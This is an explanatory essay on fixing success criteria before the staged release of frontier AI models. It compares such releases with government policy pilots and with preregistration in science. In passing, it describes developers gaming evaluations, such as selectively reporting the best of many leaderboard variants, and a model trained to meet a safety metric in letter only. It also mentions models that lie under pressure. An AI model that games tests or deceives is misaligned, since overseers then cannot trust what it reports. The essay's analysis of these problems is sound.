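# Fixing success criteria before staged deployment of frontier AI systems

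## Staged deployment, policy pilots and the parts of a success criterion

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, each with wider access than the last. Developers of frontier AI systems (the most capable models of their day) use it when they are unsure what a new model will do, or what people will do with it, once many people have access. A typical release has a limited stage, in which a chosen group uses the model under restrictions, and then a general release, in which any customer or member of the public can use it. Before the general release, somebody has to decide whether the limited stage went well enough. A success criterion states what that stage must show for access to widen. Pre-specification means writing down and dating the criterion before anyone has seen results.

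A developer can limit access by person, by capability, by use and by time, and most limited stages mix these. The rules of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives cybersecurity defenders early access to Google's models, mostly limit people and uses. Google runs background checks on the organisations that apply. Members may give access only to their own security teams and may not share or resell it. They may carry out tasks that would serve an attacker as well as a defender, such as analysing malware, but only for defence or academic research. To limit capability, a developer can offer a smaller version of the model or withhold features such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). A limit on time is an end date for the stage, and developers often leave that date open.

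### From GPT-2 to hosted models

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only the smallest version that month, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). It held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion later. The whole release took nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, describes the purpose of the staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

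*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, lists several things that gave the company confidence to publish the two largest versions, including minimal evidence of misuse so far, what it had learned about beneficial uses, and its work with partners. These reasons are sensible, but they don't specify how much misuse would have stopped the next release.

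In 2019, releasing a model of this kind meant publishing its weights, the file of learned parameters, for anyone to download. Because a published file can't be recalled, OpenAI staged the release by model size, starting with smaller versions. Staged releases can also fail if weights leak early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

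Developers of the strongest models now mostly keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access over the internet. In one stage of a release, a developer can now give the full-strength model to a few hundred firms, watch how they use it, alter it overnight and cut anyone off. It can even undo a general release. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its public Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Such an order could not have recalled GPT-2 once its weights were public. The meaning of "staged release" has also loosened. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* defines it as release over a predetermined period, but people now often use it to mean little more than starting with a few users and adding more later.

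Limited first stages became common in 2026, especially for models good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The Deep View's *OpenAI expands Mythos rival to wider audience* reported that in April OpenAI widened its own scheme for vetted defenders to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Quartz (2026) reported that in July Google gave Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to frontline defenders first. Google did the same with its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that outside Google only the more than 650 organisations in the Fairwind Program could use it, and that they received a version without its cyber guardrails (the safeguards that make the model refuse to help with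 attacks). Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone, which in practice meant paying developers and businesses and subscribers to two of Google's paid plans.

### Policy pilots

Governments have a longer record with this kind of decision. A policy pilot tries out a public policy on part of the population before the government decides whether to introduce it everywhere. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British pilots for the Cabinet Office, called a pilot a "test run" whose results should help to shape the final policy. Impact pilots measure what a policy does to people's lives and process pilots explore how best to deliver it, though many pilots try to do both. A limited stage for an AI model usually combines the two as well, because the developer wants to know whether the model causes harm and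 whether its monitoring staff can keep up with the reports.

The difficulty in an impact pilot is knowing what would have happened without the policy. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people on a job programme are in work a year later, but 55 of them would have found work anyway. The programme then accounts for only five of those jobs. Comparing people before and after the programme does not isolate the programme's effect, because the economy may have improved in the meantime. Comparing those who signed up with those who did not doesn't isolate it either, because people who sign up tend to be keener to find work.

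Random assignment avoids this problem. A lottery decides who enters the programme and who goes into the control group, which carries on without it. The groups then differ only by chance in age, motivation and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If 60% of the programme group and 55% of the control group are in work at the end, the best estimate of the programme's effect is 5 percentage points, with some uncertainty because of chance differences between the groups. Jowell described a British randomised trial, the Employment Retention and Advancement scheme, which was to offer advisers and financial incentives to low-waged workers at six sites and measure whether they kept their jobs and moved up more than they otherwise would have. For policies that act on a whole school or job centre, he recommended randomly assigning whole schools or centres. With an AI model, it would often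 make sense to assign whole organisations, because colleagues share tools and habits.

### The six parts of a success criterion

A hypothetical developer has a new model that can work unsupervised for hours on a customer's computers. It gives the model to 200 vetted organisations for eight weeks, then must decide whether to move to general release.

A complete success criterion for this developer fits in one sentence, if a long one:

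*On the last day of week eight, general release goes ahead if the new model takes actions its users did not permit at no more than half the rate of the current public model on the same kinds of task, with the whole 95% confidence interval for that ratio below one half; otherwise access stays with the 200 organisations, and the developer's safety board must approve a repair and a second stage.*

| Part | In the example | What can happen without it |
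|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Actions the user did not permit, per task | The developer picks whichever measure came out well |
| Comparison | The current public model on the same kinds of task | Nobody can tell whether 2 such actions in 1,000 tasks is progress |
| Pass mark | Half the current rate | Any improvement, however slight, counts as success |
| Evidence standard | The whole 95% confidence interval below the mark | A lucky run on a small number of tasks is enough |
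| Date | The last day of week eight | The developer stops on a good day, or waits for one |
| Decision rule | Release, or stay limited and repair | A bad result leads to a discussion and nothing else |

The pass mark and the evidence standard are easy to confuse, but an observed ratio can be below the pass mark without meeting the evidence standard. Suppose the current model takes 40 unpermitted actions in 10,000 tasks and the new one takes 15. The ratio is 0.375, which is below one half, but 15 is a small count, and another eight weeks might have produced 10 or 22. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. For a ratio *r* of two rare rates, with counts *a* and *b*, it runs approximately from $r\,e^{-1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b}}$ to $r\,e^{1.96\sqrt{1/a+1/b}}$, if the tasks are independent of one another. In this example the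 interval is 0.21 to 0.68, which includes ratios above one half, so the criterion is not met. With ten times as many tasks and the same rates (400 against 150 in 100,000), the interval narrows to 0.31 to 0.45, and the new model passes.

Other industries often set such criteria early. Under risk management standards, an organisation sets its criteria during planning, before anyone analyses a risk, and also decides then how it will measure success or failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with those standards.

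### What a success criterion is not

AI companies publish levels, arguments and figures about their models, several of which can be mistaken for success criteria. The most likely to mislead is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, Google assesses whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable, considering how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is and what comparable public models already offer.

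A capability threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards, and it determines how much protection the model needs. It doesn't show whether eight weeks with 200 organisations went well. A model can delete its customers' files without having reached any threshold, and good safeguards can allow the general release of a model that has reached one. A limited stage can also begin before the developer has formally established which thresholds the model has reached. Google, for example, allows itself to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk outside deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

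A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google's framework calls for one when a model reaches a critical level. Such an argument can draw on many kinds of evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, discusses dangerous capabilities, the coverage of the safeguards, their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them) and external testing. The result of a limited stage can be one more piece of evidence. A developer can write a safety case after all the results are in and decide then how much each should count, whereas a success criterion commits the developer in advance to how one of them will count.

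Product launch metrics have only some of the six parts. When Argon went on general release, Google said that teams using it in its Antigravity coding tool had raised their agentic code submissions by more than 35% and cut rollbacks (withdrawals of faulty code) by nearly a third, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). These figures include an outcome and a comparison but no pass mark, and there was no public rule under which a gain of 10% would have kept the model back.

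The public mostly gets general statements of aims. At the September launch, Google promised wider access after additional testing (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) gave the condition as Google being convinced that the model was sufficiently robust. Google also intended to refine its safeguards using the early group's feedback and to widen access "as soon as possible" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). These aims are reasonable, but it is hard to tell from them which finding would have kept Argon in its limited stage on 13 October. Google may well have had a stricter internal test, but the coverage of the launch did not mention one.

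### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Pilots and limited stages have the same basic shape: part of the population gets the new thing first, and a decision about everyone else follows. They also share a pressure to expand. Jowell found that governments had too often rolled a policy out before its pilot had finished, and that in some cases the policy was already so firmly in place that the pilot had no real chance of changing it. He even advised against names such as "trailblazer" and "pathfinder", because they raise expectations and make neutral evaluation harder. ("Preview", a favourite word of AI companies, has the same defect.)

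In September 2026, Google was in a similar position to a minister with a manifesto promise. Mills noted that nearly a year had passed since Google's last flagship generation, that a major model promised for June had never appeared, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead. This does not prove that Google cut the limited stage short, but it does mean the company had strong reasons to want a good result quickly, and vague criteria do the most damage under those conditions.

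Staged deployment is less like a policy pilot in how long it lasts. Many policies take time to become established, and Jowell warned that early results can mislead, so serious pilots often run for years. An AI developer rarely waits that long, since the model may be out of date by then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so Argon's 13 days were short by that standard too. The short duration is partly offset by the amount of data, since two hundred organisations can run an enormous number of tasks in a week and the developer can log every one. But harms that take months to develop, such as a gradual loss of skill among staff who rely on the model, will not show up in eight weeks however many tasks are run.

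Adversaries are a bigger problem. Some people will try to cheat a benefit scheme, but few pilots face skilled opponents who search for a weakness, share it and use it at scale within days. AI safeguards face such people from the first day of general release. The vetting that makes a limited stage safe also keeps them out of it, so 200 carefully chosen organisations would probably produce no cyberattacks in eight weeks even if the safeguards did not work at all.

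Finally, researchers usually keep a policy more or less unchanged while they pilot it, whereas developers repair a model during a staged deployment. Those repairs are often right for users, but the model at the end of a stage may differ from the one that produced the early data. With Argon the difference was even larger, because Fairwind members had a version without cyber guardrails and the public got one with them. These defenders could tell Google a good deal about what the model was able to do, but very little about whether the guardrails would hold. To test the guardrails, Google had to rely on red teams, testers inside and outside the company who play the part of attackers.

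## The argument for fixing criteria in advance, and its critics

The case for pre-specification comes mostly from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers have long argued about it. Applied to a staged deployment, it has five premises:

1. The people who run a rollout gain from its expansion.
2. The results of a limited stage are usually mixed enough for people to read them either way.
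3. People who choose the test after seeing the results tend to choose one that the product passed.
4. People can write useful criteria beforehand.
5. A poor criterion fixed in advance costs less than a free choice afterwards.

*Conclusion: whoever runs a rollout should fix its success criteria before the limited stage begins.*

Premises 1 to 3 describe a bias, and according to premises 4 and 5, there is a remedy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One can accept that the bias is real and still reject the remedy, and the best critics come close to doing so.

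### Motive and opportunity

Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, found that policymakers involved in British policy pilots want proof of success that they can defend in public, and are uncomfortable with findings that might damage them. Local staff worry that evaluators will find too little improvement and that their own hard work will be wasted. These concerns can put pressure on an evaluation even when everyone involved is honest.

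An AI developer usually has more money at stake than a ministry. A harmful release could hurt the developer too, and its safety staff may be happy to find problems. But the harm is uncertain and may come much later, while a delay costs revenue from the first day. Premise 1 is therefore true of almost any commercial release.

The second premise rests partly on arithmetic. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a "nefarious researcher" with 100 outcome variables and a programme that has no effect on any of them. A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. So about five of the 100 variables will show a significant difference by chance, and on average half of those will point in the direction the researcher wants.

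The same thing can happen to the developer with 200 organisations. Suppose it tracks 20 measures, such as complaints, time saved and faulty code, and the new model is in truth no better than the old one on any of them. On each measure, the new model has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. With 100 measures it is 92%. (Real measures overlap, which usually lowers these figures.)

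Olken also cites a real example from 2012, when Casey, Glennerster and Miguel showed how researchers with opposite agendas could have picked significant results from one evaluation of aid to tell two coherent but contradictory stories.

Some results leave little room for interpretation. If a new model deletes a hospital's records in its second week, the failure will be clear without statistical analysis. Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, contrast five-year mortality, which leaves researchers little choice of measure, with "community empowerment", which they could measure in many ways. The usefulness of a general AI model, like community empowerment, can be measured in many ways.

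### Do people choose the test they passed?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did.

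Between the earlier and later trials, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare their primary outcome. All of the later teams registered their trials before publishing, while none of the earlier teams had. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if investigators had not declared their primary outcomes in advance, almost half of the 25 might have reported a success, and results after 2000 might have looked much like those before.

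This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. They checked some rival explanations and found them unconvincing. For example, 64% of the later trials compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the change. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, researchers cannot use these data to separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

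The registry opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before that year, according to the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list. Registration can't have fixed the outcome measures of those trials before they started, but at best did so before the investigators saw the final results.

*Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a different study of the same registry, bears more directly on the premise. It examined completed trials in the registry as of November 2014 and found that those whose primary outcome had changed were more likely to report a statistically significant primary outcome. This too is only an association, since investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, but it is what one would expect if some of them chose the new outcome after seeing that its result was significant.

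Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results for the first hypothesis in each paper were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

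Some of that gap may have causes other than bias, since researchers choose the format themselves and may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a closer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses, though O'Mahony also left the cause open.

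Parapsychology is an unusually good test case because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests at the usual significance level should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* compared 25 early registered reports in the field with 35 other papers. In the registered reports, 8.4% of tests were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), which is compatible with chance. In the other papers, 28.4% were significant (21.5% to 36.4%).

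Looser forms of commitment seem to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and compared 193 psychology studies whose plans had been posted in advance with similar studies that had no posted plan, matched one to one. The average share of positive results was 69% with a plan and 68% without. The studies with plans had larger samples, which makes real effects easier to detect and could have hidden a reduction in bias, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

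A study in economics shows why a posted plan may achieve so little. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They found that registrations often lack enough detail to limit what researchers do once they have the data. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the results, but there was significantly less p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result becomes significant) where researchers had also filed a complete analysis plan.

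The size of the bias is disputed. Olken cites an analysis of over 50,000 regression results in economics, which suggested that 10% to 20% of the significant results should not have counted as significant. He considers results reported at a p-value of 0.05 (a 5% probability of so large a difference by chance). If 15% of them really belong at 0.20, the average is $0.85\times0.05+0.15\times0.20=0.0725$, which is higher than reported, but not drastically so. The same analysis found no sign of the problem in randomised trials.

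Olken thinks economists behave fairly well because readers know which outcomes to expect, many journals require authors to publish their data, and economics has no equivalent of drug trials in which billions of dollars may depend on whether a p-value is 0.049 or 0.051. The financial stakes of a frontier AI release are closer to those of a drug trial.

A staged deployment is also harder to check from outside than a research study. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that open data and materials can serve much of the purpose of preregistration, since anyone can then run the tests the researchers left out. But a developer can rarely publish its customers' logs, and Duflo and colleagues point out that most readers don't have time to reanalyse data.

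AI companies have already used this sort of freedom. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before launching Llama 4. The leaderboard's rules let a company publish its best variant's score and withhold the rest. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta was choosing among models rather than tests, but the statistical advantage is the same.

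On balance, the direction of the bias in premise 3 is well supported. Its size probably depends on the stakes and on how much outsiders can see, and both are reasons to expect a large bias in AI releases.

### The economists' case for restraint

Premise 4 looks weakest when researchers try to plan everything. Olken describes a paper with one main table and ten follow-up tables, each of which can come out positive, negative or zero. If each question depends on the previous answer, a complete plan has to cover $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible regressions. Some early plans in economics ran to more than 50 pages and could still omit the hypothesis that turned out to matter.

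Duflo and colleagues add that planning often comes at the worst time, just before a field experiment starts, when a researcher may have to choose between polishing the plan and checking that the survey questions make sense in every language. A mistake in the survey may be impossible to fix later. Conditions also change during a study, and a norm of ignoring unplanned analyses would discourage researchers from following up on surprises.

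They recommend a short plan that covers the key outcomes, the tests and what is still uncertain. They see it as a record of initial intentions rather than a binding contract.

Both papers sometimes criticise pre-analysis plans, but their criticisms give a developer little reason to avoid writing criteria. An economist's tree of analyses is large because the economist wants to know why a programme worked, while the developer in the example only has to decide whether to widen access. Olken recommends naming one or a few primary outcomes in many contexts, and he thinks this is a "huge advantage" when a partner has a vested interest in the result. Duflo and colleagues also make an exception for such cases. A developer testing its own model has a clear vested interest in the result.

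People who try to fix criteria in advance may still write poor ones. *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* found that in 2012 only 57.6% of registered primary outcomes named a specific measure and, where needed, a meaningful time frame, up from 38.2% in 2008 and 2009. One record listed 52 primary outcomes, so many that registering them was of little use.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides an AI example, quoting the numerical conditions that xAI set for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have met that condition. Premise 4 is therefore true in the sense that people can write useful criteria for a simple decision, but the criteria they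 write can also be precise and almost worthless.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky made the most developed case against premise 5 in February 2026. In 2023 he had helped devise responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies state what safeguards their models will need as they become more capable. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy. The new version, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates to 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally if risks became too high.

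One of Karnofsky's objections is that a company may bind itself to the wrong thing. AI changes quickly, and a commitment that seemed wise two years ago can direct people away from more useful work. His example is computer security. Under the old policy, Anthropic worked hard to protect its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many more threats.

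He also expects people to follow only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable. If a requirement takes enormous work for a small gain in safety, staff may look for the easiest way to meet it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Karnofsky's most worrying point is about the pressure the old policy put on risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed them. He does not think the company's judgments were unreasonable, but he disliked having to make them under that pressure.

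The evidence was often too weak to counter such pressure. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to expect a single clear line between safe and dangerous.

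In the same account, Karnofsky also describes a benefit of commitments. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks in the areas that most concerned it. The work involved many teams with different priorities, and a public goal helped coordinate them. He concludes that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

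Some of his objections are weaker for a success criterion that covers one release. Committing to the wrong thing is much less of a worry over eight weeks than over several years, because the developer already has the model and knows roughly what its customers will do with it. The developer in the example also has less reason to distort the measurement, because failure would mean repairing the model and running a second stage, which is painful but does not threaten the company's existence.

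The other objections do apply. A team that has to halve the rate of unpermitted actions could train the model to ask for permission before every trivial step, which would meet the criterion but annoy users. Somebody also has to decide which actions were unpermitted. If the pass mark allows 20 and the count stands at 21, that person will judge borderline cases more leniently. Fixing the criterion removes the freedom to choose the test, but it shifts some of the pressure to the counting. The developer therefore also needs to define the outcome precisely and, ideally, have someone without a stake in the release do the counting.

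Abandoning a commitment can do harm of its own, because other people may have relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated Anthropic's revision of its policy as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy. That is true, but the dispute might have been milder if everyone had understood from the start how firm each part was.

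### Fixed and amendable

Much of the disagreement goes away if a criterion can be both fixed and amendable. Under this approach, the developer records a dated version and can change it only openly, giving the reason and keeping the original on record.

Researchers already fix criteria in advance. The American Economic Association's registry timestamps each entry and logs every later edit. Duflo and colleagues recommend limiting edits to one or two milestones, because a long series of amendments makes it hard to tell what the researchers originally planned. If researchers add an analysis, they should show the planned one beside it and label both. They can also publish a "populated" plan, a short document that reports the results of the planned analyses and explains any that are missing.

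Medicine allows more than this in rare cases. Olken describes a trial whose primary outcome is death. Far fewer patients die than the investigators expected, so the trial can't detect a difference between treatments. The investigators may be able to add serious illness to the outcome if they have seen only the combined data and don't know which treatment group is doing better. The developer's safety board could likewise broaden the definition of unpermitted actions if they are much rarer than expected for both models together, provided it does so before anyone compares the two.

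Amendments could restore the freedom to choose criteria that suit the results. In ClinicalTrials.gov, changed outcomes are associated with significant results, which suggests that this does happen. Researchers could find that association only because the registry had kept the earlier versions, whereas a developer that quietly revises an internal document leaves no such record.

This changes the comparison in premise 5. If the criterion proves to be poor, the developer can drop it, but has to say so in writing, explain why, and report how the model did against the original. That can be embarrassing and takes time, but it is a much smaller burden than being forced to follow a bad rule. This makes the premise very plausible for a short stage of a single release, though nobody has measured the two burdens side by side.

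### Which outcomes the argument covers

The argument is strongest for outcomes that people can define in advance and count during the stage, such as unpermitted actions or the share of attacks in which testers get past the safeguards. For these outcomes, a developer can fix all six parts of the criterion with little risk of regretting it.

The argument is weaker for broad qualities such as usefulness, because no single measure captures them. Duflo and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure how to measure something to list the candidate measures and say what information they will use to choose between them. A developer can do the same. This leaves some room for choice, but much less than if the developer could choose freely among 20 measures.

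Karnofsky is largely right about commitments for models that do not yet exist. A company knows too little about these models' abilities, and about what its competitors will be doing, to set a sensible pass mark years ahead, and a mistake may have enormous consequences.

A developer can't write a criterion for a harm that nobody has thought of, but it can decide beforehand who will look for surprises and who has the power to stop the rollout because of them. Unplanned evidence against expansion should count for more than unplanned evidence for it, because the bias described in premises 1 to 3 is towards expansion, and a team eager to release its model is unlikely to invent a reason for delay.

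Unexpected benefits are harder to handle. Olken quotes a joke by William Easterly in which Columbus has to file an evaluation plan for reaching the Indies by sailing west. He finds America, the evaluators report that sailing west had no effect on reaching the Indies, and his funding ends. If the model misses its pass mark but proves remarkably good at something else, the developer can keep its criterion and still pursue that benefit by making it the primary outcome of a second limited stage.

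## What a limited stage is for

A developer can write down all six parts of a criterion and still gain nothing from them if it has in effect already decided to release. Evidence helps with a decision only when some possible result would change it.

A rough calculation for the developer with 200 organisations shows how much the value of a limited stage depends on whether the developer would act on the results. Suppose it thinks the new model has a 20% chance of a serious fault. General release would earn 10 million dollars if the model is sound and lose 30 million if it is faulty, so releasing at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times30=2$ million on average. Suppose also that the limited stage would reveal a fault three times in four and never raise a false alarm, and that the developer would hold back a model it knew to be faulty. The chance of releasing a faulty model then falls from 20%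 to 5%, and the average rises to $0.8\times10-0.05\times30=6.5$ million. The stage is therefore worth 4.5 million before its own costs. If the developer would release the model whatever it found, the average would stay at 2 million, however good the data.

The eight weeks might still be useful for other reasons. Support staff could practise on a few customers, and those customers would get to use a better model. But a developer with these aims needs different participants and measures from one that is deciding whether to release.

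### Settled policies and open ones

Jowell advised governments not to run a pilot if the policy and the way of delivering it are both already fixed. He still recommended piloting policies that a government had promised in its manifesto, because a pilot can reveal, for example, that a policy harms a particular group while the mistake is still easy to correct. Once a minister has promised a policy, an impact pilot has little influence on whether it goes ahead, but a process pilot can still change how officials deliver it. Jowell therefore wanted departments to state in advance which kind of pilot they were running, so that the methods and timetable would suit it.

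His examples show that it can be hard to tell from outside whether a pilot's results mattered, because a scheme can be extended or dropped regardless of the findings. In the Public Defenders Pilot, which tested salaried defence lawyers in the English criminal courts, the government made no promise to extend the scheme unless the benefits outweighed the costs. With the Education Maintenance Allowance, which paid teenagers from poorer families to stay in education, ministers had more or less committed themselves to extending the scheme beforehand. Researchers measured its effects against matched areas without the allowance, and the government then introduced it nationally. Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers, ran as a pilot for several years but never went national, because a general election brought in a government that preferred a tax credit and a minimum wage.

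An AI developer that has announced a date for general release is in much the same position as the ministers with their allowance. A criterion for the release itself would be only for show. But the developer can still use the limited stage to decide how many people it needs to review alerts, or which features to leave switched off at first, and it should write criteria for those decisions.

### Four reasons to run a pilot

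The distinction between impact and process covers what a pilot measures, but people also run pilots for reasons that have little to do with measurement. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, examined three English health and social care programmes of the 2000s, using 31 interviews with officials, evaluators and local managers. They distinguish four purposes:

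- *Experimentation* tests whether a policy works, and assumes that people are genuinely unsure whether it beats current practice.
- *Early implementation* starts the change in some places as a first step towards a national rollout.
- *Demonstration* uses the most capable places to show others how to do it well.
- *Learning* is for policies that nobody yet knows how to put into practice.

In their advice to officials, Ettelt and Mays (2015), in *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, use three headings instead: testing effectiveness, promoting implementation and developing policy through local innovation. The exact number matters less than the fact that each purpose calls for a different design. For the developer in the example, the differences might look like this:

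| Purpose | Which 200 organisations to choose | A result that would change something |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation | A cross-section of likely customers, some of them kept on the current model | Unpermitted actions are as common as before, so access stays limited |
| Early implementation | As many large customers as the developer can support | Installation takes three weeks, so the developer simplifies it before adding more customers |
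| Demonstration | The most skilled users | Even the best teams gain little, so there is nothing yet to show others |
| Learning | A varied group willing to change how they work | One way of supervising the model works best, so it becomes the default |

A single stage can serve several of these purposes, but the purposes can conflict. A developer that picks the most skilled users to impress everyone else will probably underestimate how often ordinary customers run into trouble.

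The purpose of a limited stage also has to be settled before the stage is designed. In the Partnerships for Older People Projects, 29 local partnerships ran more than 600 projects to help older people avoid or delay going into hospital. The Department of Health chose evaluators who planned to study which kinds of project worked in which settings, and then asked them to measure overall impact. By then the evaluators could no longer select control groups, so they had to construct a comparison from a general household survey.

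Officials can also begin with a clear purpose and lose it. The Individual Budgets pilots, which began in 2006 in 13 local authorities, gave people who needed social care money to spend on services they chose. Evaluators randomly assigned people to a budget or the usual services. At first, Ettelt and colleagues write, the pilots and their evaluation had almost the same purpose. Then in October 2006 a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would soon become national policy. Local staff had to prepare for this while explaining to people in the control group why they could not have a budget yet. The evaluators could go on measuring, but the minister had already made the decision that their results were supposed to inform. Officials still had plenty to learn about delivery, since there was no established method for setting the size of a person's budget.

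### A trial intended to persuade

The Whole System Demonstrator programme was a large randomised trial with an even more awkward mixture of purposes. It tested telehealth, in which staff monitor symptoms such as high blood pressure from a distance, and telecare, which sends safety alerts about people who receive social care. More than 6,000 people at three sites took part, and the evaluators randomised GP practices rather than individual patients. They let each site choose its own equipment and organise its own monitoring, but set strict rules about who could join, excluding anyone who had already used telehealth or telecare.

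This rule makes sense in an experiment, but it frustrated some of the local managers. Two of the three sites had experience with the technology, and managers had applied expecting to show the rest of the country how to use it, as the word "demonstrator" suggests. Instead, they had to leave out the users they knew best. Meanwhile, the Department of Health was paying for an "Action Network" alongside the trial, partly to encourage other NHS organisations to consider investing in the same technology, which it had little reason to do if it was truly unsure whether the technology worked.

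People whom Ettelt and colleagues interviewed suggested that a key motive for paying for such a demanding trial was to win over professionals who doubted the technology and resisted it. Randomised trials carry great weight in health policy, so a favourable result would have been a powerful argument. A rigorous design is therefore weak evidence that the people paying for it are open to a bad result.

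The trial can still produce a sound estimate if its evaluators are independent, even when the sponsor wants a particular answer. Ettelt and Mays warn officials that academics will want to publish their findings whether or not these suit the minister. AI developers rarely give outsiders that much freedom. But even a sound estimate is of limited use if the sponsor has no plan for a disappointing one.

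Officials sometimes rename a pilot after its purpose changes. The government ran pilots of direct payments in residential care, which give people money to arrange their own care instead of taking what the council provides. Before there were any results, it decided to introduce the payments nationally in 2016 and renamed the pilots "trailblazers". Mays and Ettelt (2015), whose research unit was evaluating the scheme, cite it in *How to commission evaluations of national policy pilots* as an example of purposes changing midway. Jowell disliked the word "trailblazer", but here it was arguably more accurate than "pilot", because the government had already decided to go ahead.

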